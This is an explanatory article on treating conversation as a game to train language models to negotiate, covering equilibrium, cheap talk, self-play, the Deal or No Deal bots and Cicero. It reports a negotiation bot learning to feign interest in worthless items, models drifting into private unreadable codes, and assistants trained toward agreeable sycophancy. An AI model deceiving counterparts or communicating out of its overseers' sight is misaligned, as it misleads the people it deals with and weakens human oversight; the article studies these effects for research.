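# Modelling dialogue as a game to improve the strategic competence of language models

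## How a conversation can be treated as a game

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the choices of all the parties. The parties need not be opponents, and the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* (2006) allows for results that none of them intended. Economists use the theory to study auctions and price wars, and biologists use it to study animals contesting a territory. It also applies to conversations with something at stake, such as haggling over a used car. The speakers are the players, what they say are their moves, and each player's payoff is a number that represents how well the conversation ended for them.

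Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of human writing to produce text one word or word-piece at a time. Since 2017, researchers have built games of this kind for these models, either to work out what a model should say next during a conversation or to train the model on the payoffs.

The idea of treating conversation as a game is older than language models. Abulmiti (2023), in *Different Games in Dialogue*, traces it to Wittgenstein's "language games" of 1953, which tied ways of speaking to activities but did not address strategic choice. Abulmiti follows the idea through to a game-theoretic account of dialogue that Asher and colleagues published in 2017, which assumed that the conversation never ends and that a jury decides who won. *Conversation Games and a Strategic View of the Turing Test* (2025) also uses an outside judge but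 allows the conversation to end, as a trial does when the court rules.

### Strategic competence, and why a helpful assistant may lack it

Strategic competence here means choosing words for their effect on what another party will later do, when each side knows things the other does not. *GameTalk* (Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) divides it into three skills: predicting what the other party will do, choosing the action with the best outcome for the speaker given that prediction, and using talk to steer the other party towards choices that make that outcome even better.

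A model can have the first skill, knowing what the other side wants, without the other two. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) had two copies of a model negotiate the sale of a car with ten contract terms, including price and colour, and gave one side, both or neither a ranked list of what the other cared about. The informed models' written reasoning showed that they identified the other side's priorities early and accurately. Yet when only the seller had the list, the seller did worse and the buyer did better than when neither had it, because the seller used the information to accommodate the buyer. Making the models spell out a trade before each offer ("I give this, I ask for that") did not make the final agreements more efficient. The models were Qwen3-235B and, in a replication, DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025, so the result may not hold for the strongest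 current systems.

One suspected reason that models concede too early is the training that turns a raw language model into a pleasant assistant. The developer shows people pairs of answers, records which they prefer, fits a second model to predict those preferences, and trains the assistant to produce answers that the second model scores highly. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the assistant learns to agree, as *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) offers this as a possible explanation, separate from any weakness in reasoning. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that openness and eagerness for consensus, which suit an assistant, hurt a delegate, a system that bargains on somebody's behalf.

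The weakness may not show up in average scores, because it does little harm until the other side notices it. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that agents built on GPT-4o could earn as much as people in bargaining experiments, though the agents made proposals designed to win acceptance while people held out for fair exchange.

Conchello Vendrell and colleagues point to a different cause. Developers usually optimise models one reply at a time, so training does not reward a sentence that helps only five turns later. Training on the result of whole conversations would remedy both problems, so its success cannot show which one was the cause.

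### The parts of a dialogue game

Suppose Ines and Paul are fixing a meeting by email. Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, used a game of this type, and it is small enough to take apart. Each of them has a diary and a value for each free day, here with invented numbers:

| | Tuesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 4 | 9 | not free |
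| Paul | 8 | 3 | 6 |

The players are Ines and Paul. Formal treatments add a third player, called chance, which acts at random. Chance assigns Ines and Paul their diaries before the first email, much as a dealer hands out cards in poker. When a language model writes the emails, its random choice of wording also counts as chance.

A rule about turns fixes who speaks when. Here they alternate, Paul first, and each email joins a transcript that both can read.

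The private facts are the contents of the two diaries, so Ines cannot see that Thursday is a poor day for Paul, and Paul cannot see that Ines is free on Tuesday.

A player's information state is everything the player knows when speaking, namely the transcript so far and the player's own private facts. After Paul's first email, Ines's information state contains the sentence "Could we do Tuesday?" and her own row of the table. This is consistent with many possible schedules for Paul, including being free all week and being free only on Tuesday. *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (Deng, Wang and Savani, 2025) gives the textbook version, in which the whole game is a branching tree and an information set groups the points that a player cannot tell apart. A strategy is a complete plan for playing the game. Because Ines can act only on what she knows, her strategy must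 prescribe the same behaviour for all the schedules she cannot tell apart.

A dialogue move is the choice a player makes at a turn, such as which day to propose, the tone of an email, or its full text.

The conversation ends when the two players agree on a day or reach a limit on the number of emails. Each player receives a payoff only then, equal to their value for the agreed day, or zero if they did not agree on one. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a competition platform for language models, also gives rewards only at the end.

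To run such a game with language models, a researcher prompts each player separately, so that neither sees the other's diary. An ordinary program, which *Playpen* (2025) calls the game master, passes messages between the players and enforces the rules.

Suppose Ines falsely answers, "I'm afraid Thursday is the only day I can manage." If Paul believes her, he must choose between Thursday, worth 3 to him, and no meeting, worth 0. He accepts Thursday, and Ines gets 9 instead of the 4 she would have got for Tuesday. The lie helps her only because Paul doesn't know it is false, and the scoring rule gives her the points regardless of whether she told the truth.

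### Best replies, equilibrium and exploitability

Games differ in how far the players' interests conflict. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in a debate with a single winner. In a fully cooperative game, all players receive the same payoff, as in a word-guessing game where one player gives clues and the other guesses. The meeting game is mixed because Ines and Paul both lose if they fail to agree, but they prefer different days. Most negotiation is also mixed, and several useful results about zero-sum games don't hold for mixed games.

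A best reply is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others are doing. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which everyone is playing a best reply, so no player gains by changing only their own. Exploitability measures how far a set of strategies is from equilibrium. It uses each player's possible gain, which is the payoff from a best reply to the others' current strategies minus the player's current payoff. At an equilibrium, this gain is zero for everyone. Researchers often sum the gains over all players and call the total NashConv.

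A small example shows how these ideas work and where they fall short. Two negotiators each choose a firm or yielding tone without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

| | Firm | Yielding |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Yielding | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

Two firm negotiators reach no deal. If a firm negotiator faces a yielding one, the firm negotiator takes most of the value. Two yielding negotiators split it evenly.

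The even split, yielding/yielding, is not an equilibrium, because either player would get 3 instead of 2 by switching to firm. Each can therefore gain 1, so the NashConv there is 2. Firm/firm is not an equilibrium either, because a player who switches to yielding gets 1 instead of 0. The two outcomes where one player is firm and the other yields are equilibria, because the firm player would drop from 3 to 2 by yielding and the yielding player would drop from 1 to 0 by switching to firm.

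There is also an equilibrium in which both players randomise. Let q be the probability that the counterpart is firm. Then

- being firm earns 0 · q + 3 · (1 − q) = 3 − 3q
- yielding earns 1 · q + 2 · (1 − q) = 2 − q

A player will mix the two tones only if both have the same expected payoff. Setting 3 − 3q equal to 2 − q gives q = 1/2, and because the game is symmetric, each negotiator is firm half the time. Encyclopedia.com's *Game Theory* states the general rule that each player's mix leaves the other indifferent, along with Nash's proof that, under certain restrictions, every game has an equilibrium at least in mixed strategies. Here, all four cells are equally likely, so each player expects (0 + 3 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 1.5.

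That is less than the 2 that both would get by yielding. An equilibrium is stable by definition, but it need not give the players the best joint outcome or protect a player whose opponent departs from it. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does. Here, however, a player who is firm half the time earns only 0.5 on average against a counterpart who is always firm, when simply yielding would have secured 1. If a method is reported to make a model "less exploitable" in a mixed game, this therefore means that little remains to be gained by deviating from the strategies in question. It does not establish that the model would do well against an unfamiliar opponent.

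### Talk that costs nothing

Most of what people say in a negotiation isn't binding. Economists call it cheap talk, which Farrell and Rabin (1996) define in *Cheap Talk* as messages that are costless, non-binding and impossible to verify. These messages don't directly affect anyone's payoff, but they can have a large indirect effect because listeners act on what they hear.

Whether a listener should act on a message depends on the speaker's incentives. Farrell and Rabin use two tests for a statement about what the speaker intends to do. A message is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. If two friends want to eat together and one says "I'm going to the second restaurant", the message passes both tests. Ines's claim about Thursday is about a fact,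 not an intention, so only the second test applies. The claim fails that test because she would want Paul to believe it whatever her diary contained, so a wary Paul should discount it.

Every cheap-talk game also has a babbling equilibrium, in which the listener ignores all messages and the speaker therefore has no reason to make them informative. In a zero-sum game, no equilibrium does better than this, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on the subject, so the players need some common interest for messages to be worth listening to.

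Talk is of limited help in the tone game. "Let us both be reasonable" is not self-committing, because a player whose counterpart believes it gains 1 by being firm instead. "I am going to be firm" is self-committing, because a counterpart who believes it will yield. But it is not self-signalling, because a player who secretly means to yield would also like to be thought firm. Talk fails to help even if both players announce a tone at the same moment, honour the announcements when they are compatible, and play the mixed equilibrium when they clash. Announcing firm then gives a player 3 if the other announces yielding and 1.5 if the other announces firm, while announcing yielding gives 1.5 and 1 respectively. Both therefore announce firm, and each is back at the mixed equilibrium's 1.5. Talk helps more in games where clashing announcements leave a player worse off than yielding would have. For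 such games, Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, showed that talk brings about partial coordination but cannot bring about complete coordination while even a small conflict remains.

Language models do not behave quite like the players in these proofs. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) tested four small models on four repeated games, including Snowdrift, whose payoffs have the same order as those in the tone game. The models played ten rounds in pairs, either in silence or after exchanging one non-binding sentence before each round. Across all the games, models changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time in silence and 18.9% of the time with messages. With messages, the share of rounds in which both models cooperated rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game, and payoffs also rose. This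 is consistent with theory, because repetition can sustain cooperation that a single round cannot. However, much of the effect seems to come from the odd behaviour of two of the four models, which switched actions on over 90% of occasions in silence and largely stopped doing so when they exchanged messages.

### What counts as a move, and who keeps the score

The designer of a dialogue game can define a move as an entire message or as a label from a short list, such as a tone, a type of argument or a day of the week. If the move is a label, the language model writes a message that fits it.

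Labels keep the game small. With four tones and three messages from each side, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences, and a computer can examine them all. By contrast, a single message of twenty words from a vocabulary of 30,000 has about 10⁸⁹ possible forms. *Strat-Reasoner* (2026) treats the space of whole messages as effectively infinite and concludes that traditional search cannot handle it. Methods that compute an equilibrium therefore tend to use labels, while methods that learn from samples of play tend to use whole messages. However, labels leave out details, such as which offer to be "firm" about, and a model told to sound submissive may write something that does not sound submissive.

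The payoff raises a similar choice. Fixed rules can compute it when the conversation ends in something a program can read, such as an agreed day or a price. Researchers call this kind of reward verifiable, and *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that negotiation suits such rewards unusually well because the final price is an objective measure. Many conversations have no such result, so a judging model, which is a second language model, reads the transcript and awards the points instead. In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use rules to score a game about dividing up objects in one experiment and a judging model to score simulated sales calls in another.

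Both options can fail. Rules miss whatever their author left out, so the meeting game would give Ines her 9 points even if her emails were rude. A judging model can get wrong who agreed to what, and a model trained to score well with it may learn to raise its score in ways that have nothing to do with negotiating well. Training on human ratings has the same weakness, which is what made assistants agreeable in the first place.

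### Guiding the model or training it

The game can be used during the conversation, without changing the language model. A separate program chooses each move, either with a solver, which computes an equilibrium, or with a search, which tries out possible continuations and compares how they end. Gemp and colleagues use a solver and pass the chosen tone or day to the model as an instruction. This approach requires someone to specify the game beforehand, and it takes computing time in every new conversation.

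The game can also be used only during training, after which the model converses without it. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further to imitate example conversations. The model quickly learns the conventions of a negotiation, but it also learns the mistakes in the examples, because the training doesn't take into account who got the better deal.

In reinforcement learning, the model plays many conversations, and training makes the choices that led to higher payoffs more likely. In one common version, the model plays the same scenario several times and the training program compares the payoffs. Suppose a model playing Ines settles on Thursday twice and fails to agree twice. The payoffs are 9, 9, 0 and 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 4.5. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives scores of +1, +1, −1 and −1. In the scheme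 that *One Model, All Roles* (2026) builds on, every word the model wrote in a conversation gets that conversation's score. A clumsy sentence in a successful negotiation therefore gets credit too, and such misplaced credit averages out only over many conversations.

The strategy a model learns and the score it gets depend heavily on the model it plays against. A fixed counterpart is a model that does not change while the learner trains. In the tone game, a learner whose fixed counterpart always yields will learn to always be firm, and will score 3 every time. Against a firm counterpart or a copy of itself, the same learner scores 0, which could not be predicted from its training score.

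In self-play, copies of one model take all the roles, so the counterpart changes as the learner does. From the payoffs above, if a share q of the copies are firm, being firm scores (3 − 3q) − (2 − q) = 1 − 2q more than yielding. Training therefore increases firmness when fewer than half the copies are firm and reduces it when more than half are. If the copies cannot tell which role they are in, they drift towards being firm half the time, with an average score of 1.5 each. Self-play corrects the overconfidence a model learns from an opponent that yields too easily, but it does not lead the players to the outcome that would be better for both.

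### Four kinds of transfer

The always-firm learner had improved on its training measure but was useless immediately afterwards. Transfer is improvement on something the model did not train on. There are at least four kinds, which need different tests.

In transfer to new instances, the game and the counterpart stay the same, but details such as the diaries and values change. A model that fails to make this transfer has memorised its training cases. Researchers check for this with held-out scenarios, which they use only for testing.

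In a test of transfer to new counterparts, the game stays the same but the model plays with someone new. Wang and colleagues set a strict standard for this, with test counterparts that share no parameters, prompts or scoring logic with anything used in training. Passing such a test still leaves some doubt about what the model learned. In their object-dividing game, the untrained models had to learn the protocol as well as how to negotiate, and a model that has learned only to close a deal in the required format will reach more agreements with any counterpart.

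Testing transfer to a new game means changing the rules and the payoff structure, for example from scheduling a meeting to haggling over a price. Knowing the first game's format doesn't help with the second, so a gain on the second is better evidence of a general skill. This evidence is weaker the more similar the games are, and two price negotiations over different goods are nearly the same game.

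The last kind is transfer to tasks that are not games, such as mathematics problems. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan et al. (2026) trained a model by self-play in strategic games and then used it in systems where several models work on a question together. Scores rose by up to 10.0% on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, and by 3.5% on average across all the benchmarks. This kind of gain is the most surprising of the four and the hardest to interpret. The model may have learned something about other minds from the games, or it may only have learned to reason more carefully before answering, which training on almost any demanding task might teach. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need a comparison model given the same amount of training on something other than games.

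## Deal or No Deal: learning to negotiate by self-play

Deal or No Deal is a bargaining game in which two players discuss in ordinary English how to divide a few books, hats and balls. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues adapted it from an earlier research task to train negotiation bots at Facebook. Researchers still use the game. Wang and colleagues trained newer models on it in 2026, as did Hua and colleagues.

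The pool holds five to seven items. Each player has private values for the three types of item, chosen so that the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player. Some items are worth something to both players, so they cannot both score 10. The players exchange messages until one declares a deal, and then each privately enters the division they think they agreed on. If the entries match, each player scores the value of the items they receive; otherwise, both score zero. The players may also give up after ten turns, in which case both score zero.

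In one of the test games, a person and a model had these values per item:

| | Books (3 in the pool) | Hats (3) | Ball (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Model | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The person and the model both began by asking for all the books and hats. After some haggling, the person offered to take only the three books and leave the rest, and the model accepted. The person scored 3 × 2 = 6 and the model scored 3 × 2 + 1 = 7. If both had then claimed the ball, both would have scored zero. The deal is Pareto optimal, which means that no other division gives one player more without giving the other less. If the person had taken the hats and the model the rest, the person would have scored only 3 and the model only 4.

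### Imitation first, then practice

Lewis and colleagues paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to play the game with each other, and collected 5,808 conversations. They held out the conversations from 252 scenarios for testing and trained a small neural network on the rest alone, so all its English came from these games. It learned to predict both players' words and the division they settled on. It wrote fluently but gave in too easily.

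The next stage was reinforcement learning. One copy of the network learned while it negotiated with a second copy that stayed frozen. Lewis and colleagues call this self-play, although the frozen copy is strictly a fixed counterpart. After each of 4,086 simulated conversations, the training program compared the learner's score *r* with the running average *μ* and gave each of the learner's words a credit of

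γ^(T − t) · (r − μ), with γ = 0.95,

where T − t is the distance from that word to the end of the conversation. If the learner scored 8 when the average was 6, its last word got a credit of 2, and a word twenty places earlier got 2 × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.7.

### Simulating the rest of the conversation

The other improvement changed the method for choosing messages but not the network itself. A model trained to imitate tends to accept offers, because there are few ways to say yes and many ways to word a counter-offer, so each particular counter-offer has a low probability. Acceptance can therefore be the most likely reply even when it is a poor one.

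Lewis and colleagues had the program write ten candidate messages at each turn. For each candidate, it simulated the rest of the conversation five times, with the network writing both sides, and averaged the scores. It lowered the score of a simulated deal if the network predicted that the two players might enter different divisions. It then sent the candidate with the highest average. They called these simulations dialogue rollouts. The method requires fifty simulated conversations per message, and the accuracy of its forecasts depends on how well the network models the other player. Later systems used tree search, which also explores the other player's possible replies systematically.

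### Scores against the model and against people

Lewis and colleagues tested four versions on the held-out scenarios. Each score below is an average out of 10 that counts failed negotiations as zero. The tested version's score comes first, followed by its counterpart's.

| Version | Score against the imitation model | Deals reached | Score against people | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 / 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 / 5.8 | 76.5% |
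| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 / 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 / 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 / 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 / 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 / 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 / 4.2 | 57.2% |

The version with both improvements scored almost twice as many points as the imitation model when the two negotiated with each other. Against people it scored slightly more than its partners, and Facebook's own account, *Deal or no deal*, describes its performance as matching that of human negotiators. But its average score against people, 4.6, was no better than the imitation model's 4.7. The deals it closed with people were worth more to it on average, 8.0 points compared with 6.2 for the imitation model, but it closed far fewer of them.

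The cause was the counterpart in training, an imitation model that gives in when the other side repeats a demand. The learner therefore came to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, and the rollouts predicted that this would work. In this it was a milder version of the always-firm learner in the tone game. But many people preferred zero points to giving in. Their pay may have made them more willing to walk away. In the data collection, Lewis and colleagues paid a bonus only for a perfect score, and if the same terms applied in the tests, a person lost no money by rejecting a poor deal.

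### Feigned interest

In some conversations the model asked for items that were worthless to it and later gave them up as if making a concession. One pool had four books, two hats and a ball. Each hat was worth 5 to the model, and the other items were worth nothing to it. For the person, each book was worth 1, and the ball and each hat were worth 2. The model first offered the person only the ball, and the person refused. The model then offered everything except the hats, and the person agreed. The model scored 10 and the person 6.

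If the person had known that the books and ball were worth nothing to the model, they could have held out for one of the hats, which would have made the score 8 to 5 in the person's favour. No one programmed the tactic, and Lewis and colleagues describe it as learned deception. They base this on numerous transcripts but give no count of how often it happened. Demanding nearly everything at first is also an ordinary way to start haggling, so the transcripts cannot show that the network represented what the other player believed.

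### Language drift

Lewis and colleagues froze the partner because, when they let both copies learn, the conversations stopped being English. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, call this language drift, in which a model trained only to complete a task slowly loses the grammar and meaning of normal language. Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017) reproduces a conversation in which lines like its title are answered with "i can i i everything else".

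Some of these exchanges still ended in deals. According to Kahn's *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026), a string of repeated "i"s could mean "I'll have three, and you have everything else". The researchers changed the training because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people. Newspapers wrongly reported that Facebook had shut the bots down in fear.

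Drift happens because the payoff depends only on the final division. If both copies change together, any code they can both read earns the same points as English. To limit this, Lewis and colleagues froze one copy, so that the learner had to remain intelligible to a model of human speech, and followed every four reinforcement updates with one update that trained the learner to imitate the human conversations. Some drift remained, and perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses among when predicting human text, rose from 5.47 to 5.86, though part of the rise may reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English.

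Yarats and Lewis (2017), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, found a neater solution for the same game. Their network first picks one of fifty codes, each standing for a kind of message with a particular effect on the negotiation, and a separate part turns the code into a sentence. Reinforcement learning adjusted only the choice of code, so it could not damage the English. In a trial of 1,415 conversations on Mechanical Turk, this training raised the network's average score against people from 5.42 to 6.26, while its partners' rating of its language fell only from 3.68 to 3.60 out of 5. In a separate comparison of trained models, 1% of conversations contained a repeated message, compared with 12% under the older method.

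Rewarding a model for probable-sounding sentences is less effective. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) found that this preserves some of the grammar but not the link between words and what they stand for. Large modern models also drift. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on tasks new to a model causes more drift than supervised fine-tuning, and that copies trained separately on the same task become harder for each other to read.

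### Why self-play works for chess and may fail in conversation

Freezing one model preserves the language, but the other then learns against only a single opponent that is fairly easy to exploit. Self-play in which both sides learn removes that limit and has produced programs that beat the best people at chess, Go and poker. These successes depend on a mathematical property of two-player zero-sum games.

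Let *u* be player A's payoff, so that player B's is −*u*. Both players keep changing their strategies during training, and A's average payoff over all the games is *ū*. A player's regret is how much more they would have averaged by using the best single strategy throughout. Suppose that training brings both players' regret down to ε or less. Then

- against B's average strategy, nothing A could do earns more than *ū* + ε
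- against A's average strategy, nothing B could do holds A below *ū* − ε

The NashConv of the two average strategies is the difference between these limits, which is at most 2ε. As regret shrinks, the averages therefore approach an equilibrium, whose payoff is guaranteed even against people the program has never played.

The guarantee holds only for suitable self-play algorithms. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays the best reply to the opponent's last move keeps cycling through the moves, and only the player's average play converges. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore limits the guarantee for plain self-play to zero-sum games with no hidden information.

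Outside zero-sum games the proof fails, because B's payoff is no longer −*u*. The two limits then apply to different quantities, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. Reaching an equilibrium would not be enough either. Suppose two players score 10 each if they use the same code for their messages and zero if they use different codes. Every shared code is an equilibrium. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) points out that self-play will settle on one of them and gives the players no incentive to try others. A newcomer who uses a different code scores zero with the trained player, although neither is making a mistake.

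*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) concludes that in cooperative games, self-play cannot guarantee good results with people, even with infinite computing power. Its clearest example is language, since an agent that taught itself to communicate from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English.

Another player's mistakes also have different consequences in zero-sum and cooperative games. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, give two small examples using a program designed to play with a perfect player. In the zero-sum game, it would score 3 points against perfect play and gets 7 when the person errs. In the cooperative game, it would score 8 with a perfect partner, but the person's mistake reduces that to 1, the worst possible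 result. They then tested this in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Programs trained with copies of themselves did very well together and much worse with a model of human play. The pattern also appeared with real people, though less strongly.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, narrowed the gap by training an agent with a varied group of self-play partners, including earlier, less skilled versions of those partners. The agent can then work with a wider range of partners, but this method does not provide the missing guarantee.

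### One game with three payoffs

Deal or No Deal is mixed, but a small change to the scoring makes it cooperative or zero-sum. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, used this to test self-play on a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5. If a player's own items are worth X and the counterpart's are worth Y, the player receives X + λY. In the worked deal, where the model's items were worth 7 and the person's 6, the payoffs would be:

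| Payoff rule | Model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed (λ = 0) | 7 | 6 |
| Cooperative (λ = 1) | 13 | 13 |
| Strictly competitive (λ = −1) | 1 | −1 |

Two copies of GPT-3.5 played 500 games in each round. The training program kept the transcripts with above-average scores, fine-tuned the model to imitate them, and began again with the improved model, for up to ten rounds. It used no example conversations from people and no extra training to preserve the model's English. This supervised fine-tuning is a cruder method than adjusting every word according to the payoff.

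Liao and colleagues then had people on Mechanical Turk play 1,175 games with models from different rounds. Unlike Lewis and colleagues, they paid players for every point.

| | Self-play, before → after | With people, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed: average score | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Mixed: deals reached | 6.8% → 96.4% | 13.3% → 76.5% |
| Cooperative: average score | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
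| Cooperative: deals reached | 6.8% → 91.0% | 32.7% → 64.0% |

Scores in self-play rose by a factor of 14 in the mixed game and 17 in the cooperative one. When the model played with people, they rose by factors of 6 and 2.5. The cooperative gain with people was smaller partly because people had already been helping the untrained model, for instance by telling it what to enter. In self-play, the trained model outscored an untrained GPT-4, which averaged 4.3 in the mixed game and 8.8 in the cooperative one.

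The multiples are large because the starting point was low. Untrained GPT-3.5 broke the format, invented items and entered divisions that contradicted what it had just agreed. Training almost eliminated format errors. As judged by GPT-4, the share of messages that misstated a value, proposed something impossible or contradicted the discussion fell from 27% to 6% in the mixed game and from 24% to 4% in the cooperative one. Liao and colleagues contrast this honesty with the deception in the 2017 study. However, the judge's three criteria would miss feigned interest, because a model can ask for a book that is worthless to it without misstating the book's value.

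The main remaining error was poor bargaining. Only 49% of mixed games with people and 38% of cooperative ones ended in a Pareto-optimal deal, so one player could often have scored more without lowering the other's score.

### The strictly competitive version

Under the competitive payoff, the model got better at reaching agreements with itself but did not improve against GPT-4. About 95% of preliminary games with people ended without a deal. This seems odd, since the guarantee applies to zero-sum games.

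The guarantee is weak here, though. A player who always claims the entire pool can never score below zero, because the counterpart either claims something too, which cancels the deal, or claims nothing and loses by 10. If both players do this, they are at an equilibrium and never agree. A low rate of agreement therefore doesn't indicate bad play under this payoff. Because so few games had a winner, Liao and colleagues also kept zero-scoring games that ended in a valid deal, so part of the training rewarded agreement itself.

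The model learned from this to enter its counterpart's share instead of its own. When two copies both do this, their entries still match. In the worked deal, one would enter the books and the other the hats and ball, which together make up the full pool. But a person who enters their own share will clash with such a model every time. The problem of the private code has returned in the final claims, while every message is still in readable English.

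### How far the human trials answer the worry

The trials show that self-play in a mixed or cooperative game need not end in a private language, and that the gains can carry over to games with people who took no part in the training. But scores rose mostly because the models completed more games. In mixed self-play, the average score divided by the share of games with a deal is roughly 6 points per deal both before and after training. With people, the correlation between rounds of training and score was 0.29 across all games and −0.04 once Liao and colleagues left out the failed ones. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 once on 300 of the human conversations from 2017 brought its score with people to 4.8, almost the same as the best result from self-play alone.

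The results also show signs of the trouble that the theory predicts. In the cooperative game, nearly all the deals that the trained model reached with itself were Pareto optimal, but only about three in five of its deals with people were. Its score with people peaked before the tenth round and then fell. In a separate run that began with example games from GPT-4, the third round of self-play barely changed the mixed score between copies, from 5.8 to 5.6, while the score with people dropped from 5.8 to 3.6, though this is only a single run.

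Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the model to overfit to itself, and that a model trained on many people's writing may behave more like a varied group of partners than a single player. Both are plausible, but neither establishes what longer or stronger training would do.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on that point in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They trained models by reinforcement learning in self-play on related games. In one, two players exchange messages and then claim shares of ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, and the roles vary between rounds. If both claim everything, each gets five coins, for an average of (50 + 5) / 2 = 27.5. Giving all the coins to the player who values them more would average 50. Models from several families ended up claiming everything.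 The result may not carry over directly to Deal or No Deal, because overclaiming cancels the whole deal there and is safer in this game.

Training both copies on the sum of their payoffs produced near-perfect cooperation, at 49.9 points each. But when a cooperative model was paired with a greedy one, it earned 17.5 points and the greedy one earned 50.6. Piche and colleagues got better results with training that favoured actions that also helped the counterpart when the learner had recently done better than expected, and actions that hurt the counterpart when it had done worse. The resulting models averaged 41.6 points with each other and lost only narrowly to greedy ones, 26.2 to 30.0, although two of the eight training runs still produced greedy models. All the counterparts in these tests were other models.

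## Planning a move before writing the message: Cicero and tree search

The 2017 network chose its bargaining position and its wording in a single calculation, which is partly why training on payoffs damaged its English. Yarats and Lewis separated the two with codes that the network learned. In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018), He He, Derek Chen and colleagues used human-readable labels instead. A planner picks a coarse dialogue act, such as a counter-offer, and a separate generator writes a sentence that performs it. *DialoGraph* (2021), another negotiation system, used ten such acts, including inform, agree and counter-price.

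When planning is separate from writing, the planner has only a few options to compare, and it doesn't have to be a language model. It can be a program that looks ahead, as chess programs do. Cicero looks ahead on a game board and then writes messages to suit its plan, while GDP-Zero looks ahead at how the conversation could go.

### How Cicero predicts the other players

Diplomacy is a board game set in Europe just before the First World War. Seven players move armies and fleets to capture territories called supply centres, and whoever controls a majority of them wins. Each turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players, and then everyone gives their orders at the same time. One player's unit can support another's, so players need allies, but no promise is binding.

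Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues at Meta built Cicero to play Diplomacy and described it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). They had records of 125,261 online games, about 40,000 of which included conversations, totalling 12.9 million messages.

In one example, Cicero plays France and is fighting England. It proposes that both sides withdraw, and England agrees. Cicero must now estimate whether England will keep its word.

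It starts with an imitation model, which learned from the human games how likely each set of orders is, given the board and the conversation. Imitation alone is unreliable, because the model can pick up accidental links between what people say and what they do. Cicero therefore also considers what England stands to gain. A planning algorithm called piKL assumes that each player wants a high expected value but pays a penalty for straying from the imitation model's prediction. In each round of the calculation, the probability of an action *a* is proportional to

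τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ),

where τ(a) is the imitation model's probability, Q(a) is the action's expected value to that player, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose the imitation model gives England an 80% chance of withdrawing and a 20% chance of attacking, and attacking is worth 0.1 more to England. These numbers are invented, but they show what λ does:

| λ | Predicted chance that England attacks |
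|---|---|
| 1 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 40% |
| 0.01 | over 99% |

The larger λ is, the more Cicero predicts that people will act as people in the records did after similar conversations, rather than do whatever benefits them most. It treats a promise as less reliable only to the extent that breaking it would benefit the player who made it, and it has no separate test for whether an incoming message is a lie.

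England's best orders depend on what France orders, and vice versa. The algorithm therefore updates each player's probabilities against the others' current ones and averages the results over many rounds. These averages approach an equilibrium of the game with the penalty included. Cicero repeats the calculation for each other player, using only its conversation with that player, because an enemy does not know what Cicero has arranged with an ally.

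The expected values come from self-play, with the same penalty for unusual behaviour. A program trained by self-play without human data had done badly with several human players, even in a version of Diplomacy without messages, because it did not follow the conventions that human allies expected.

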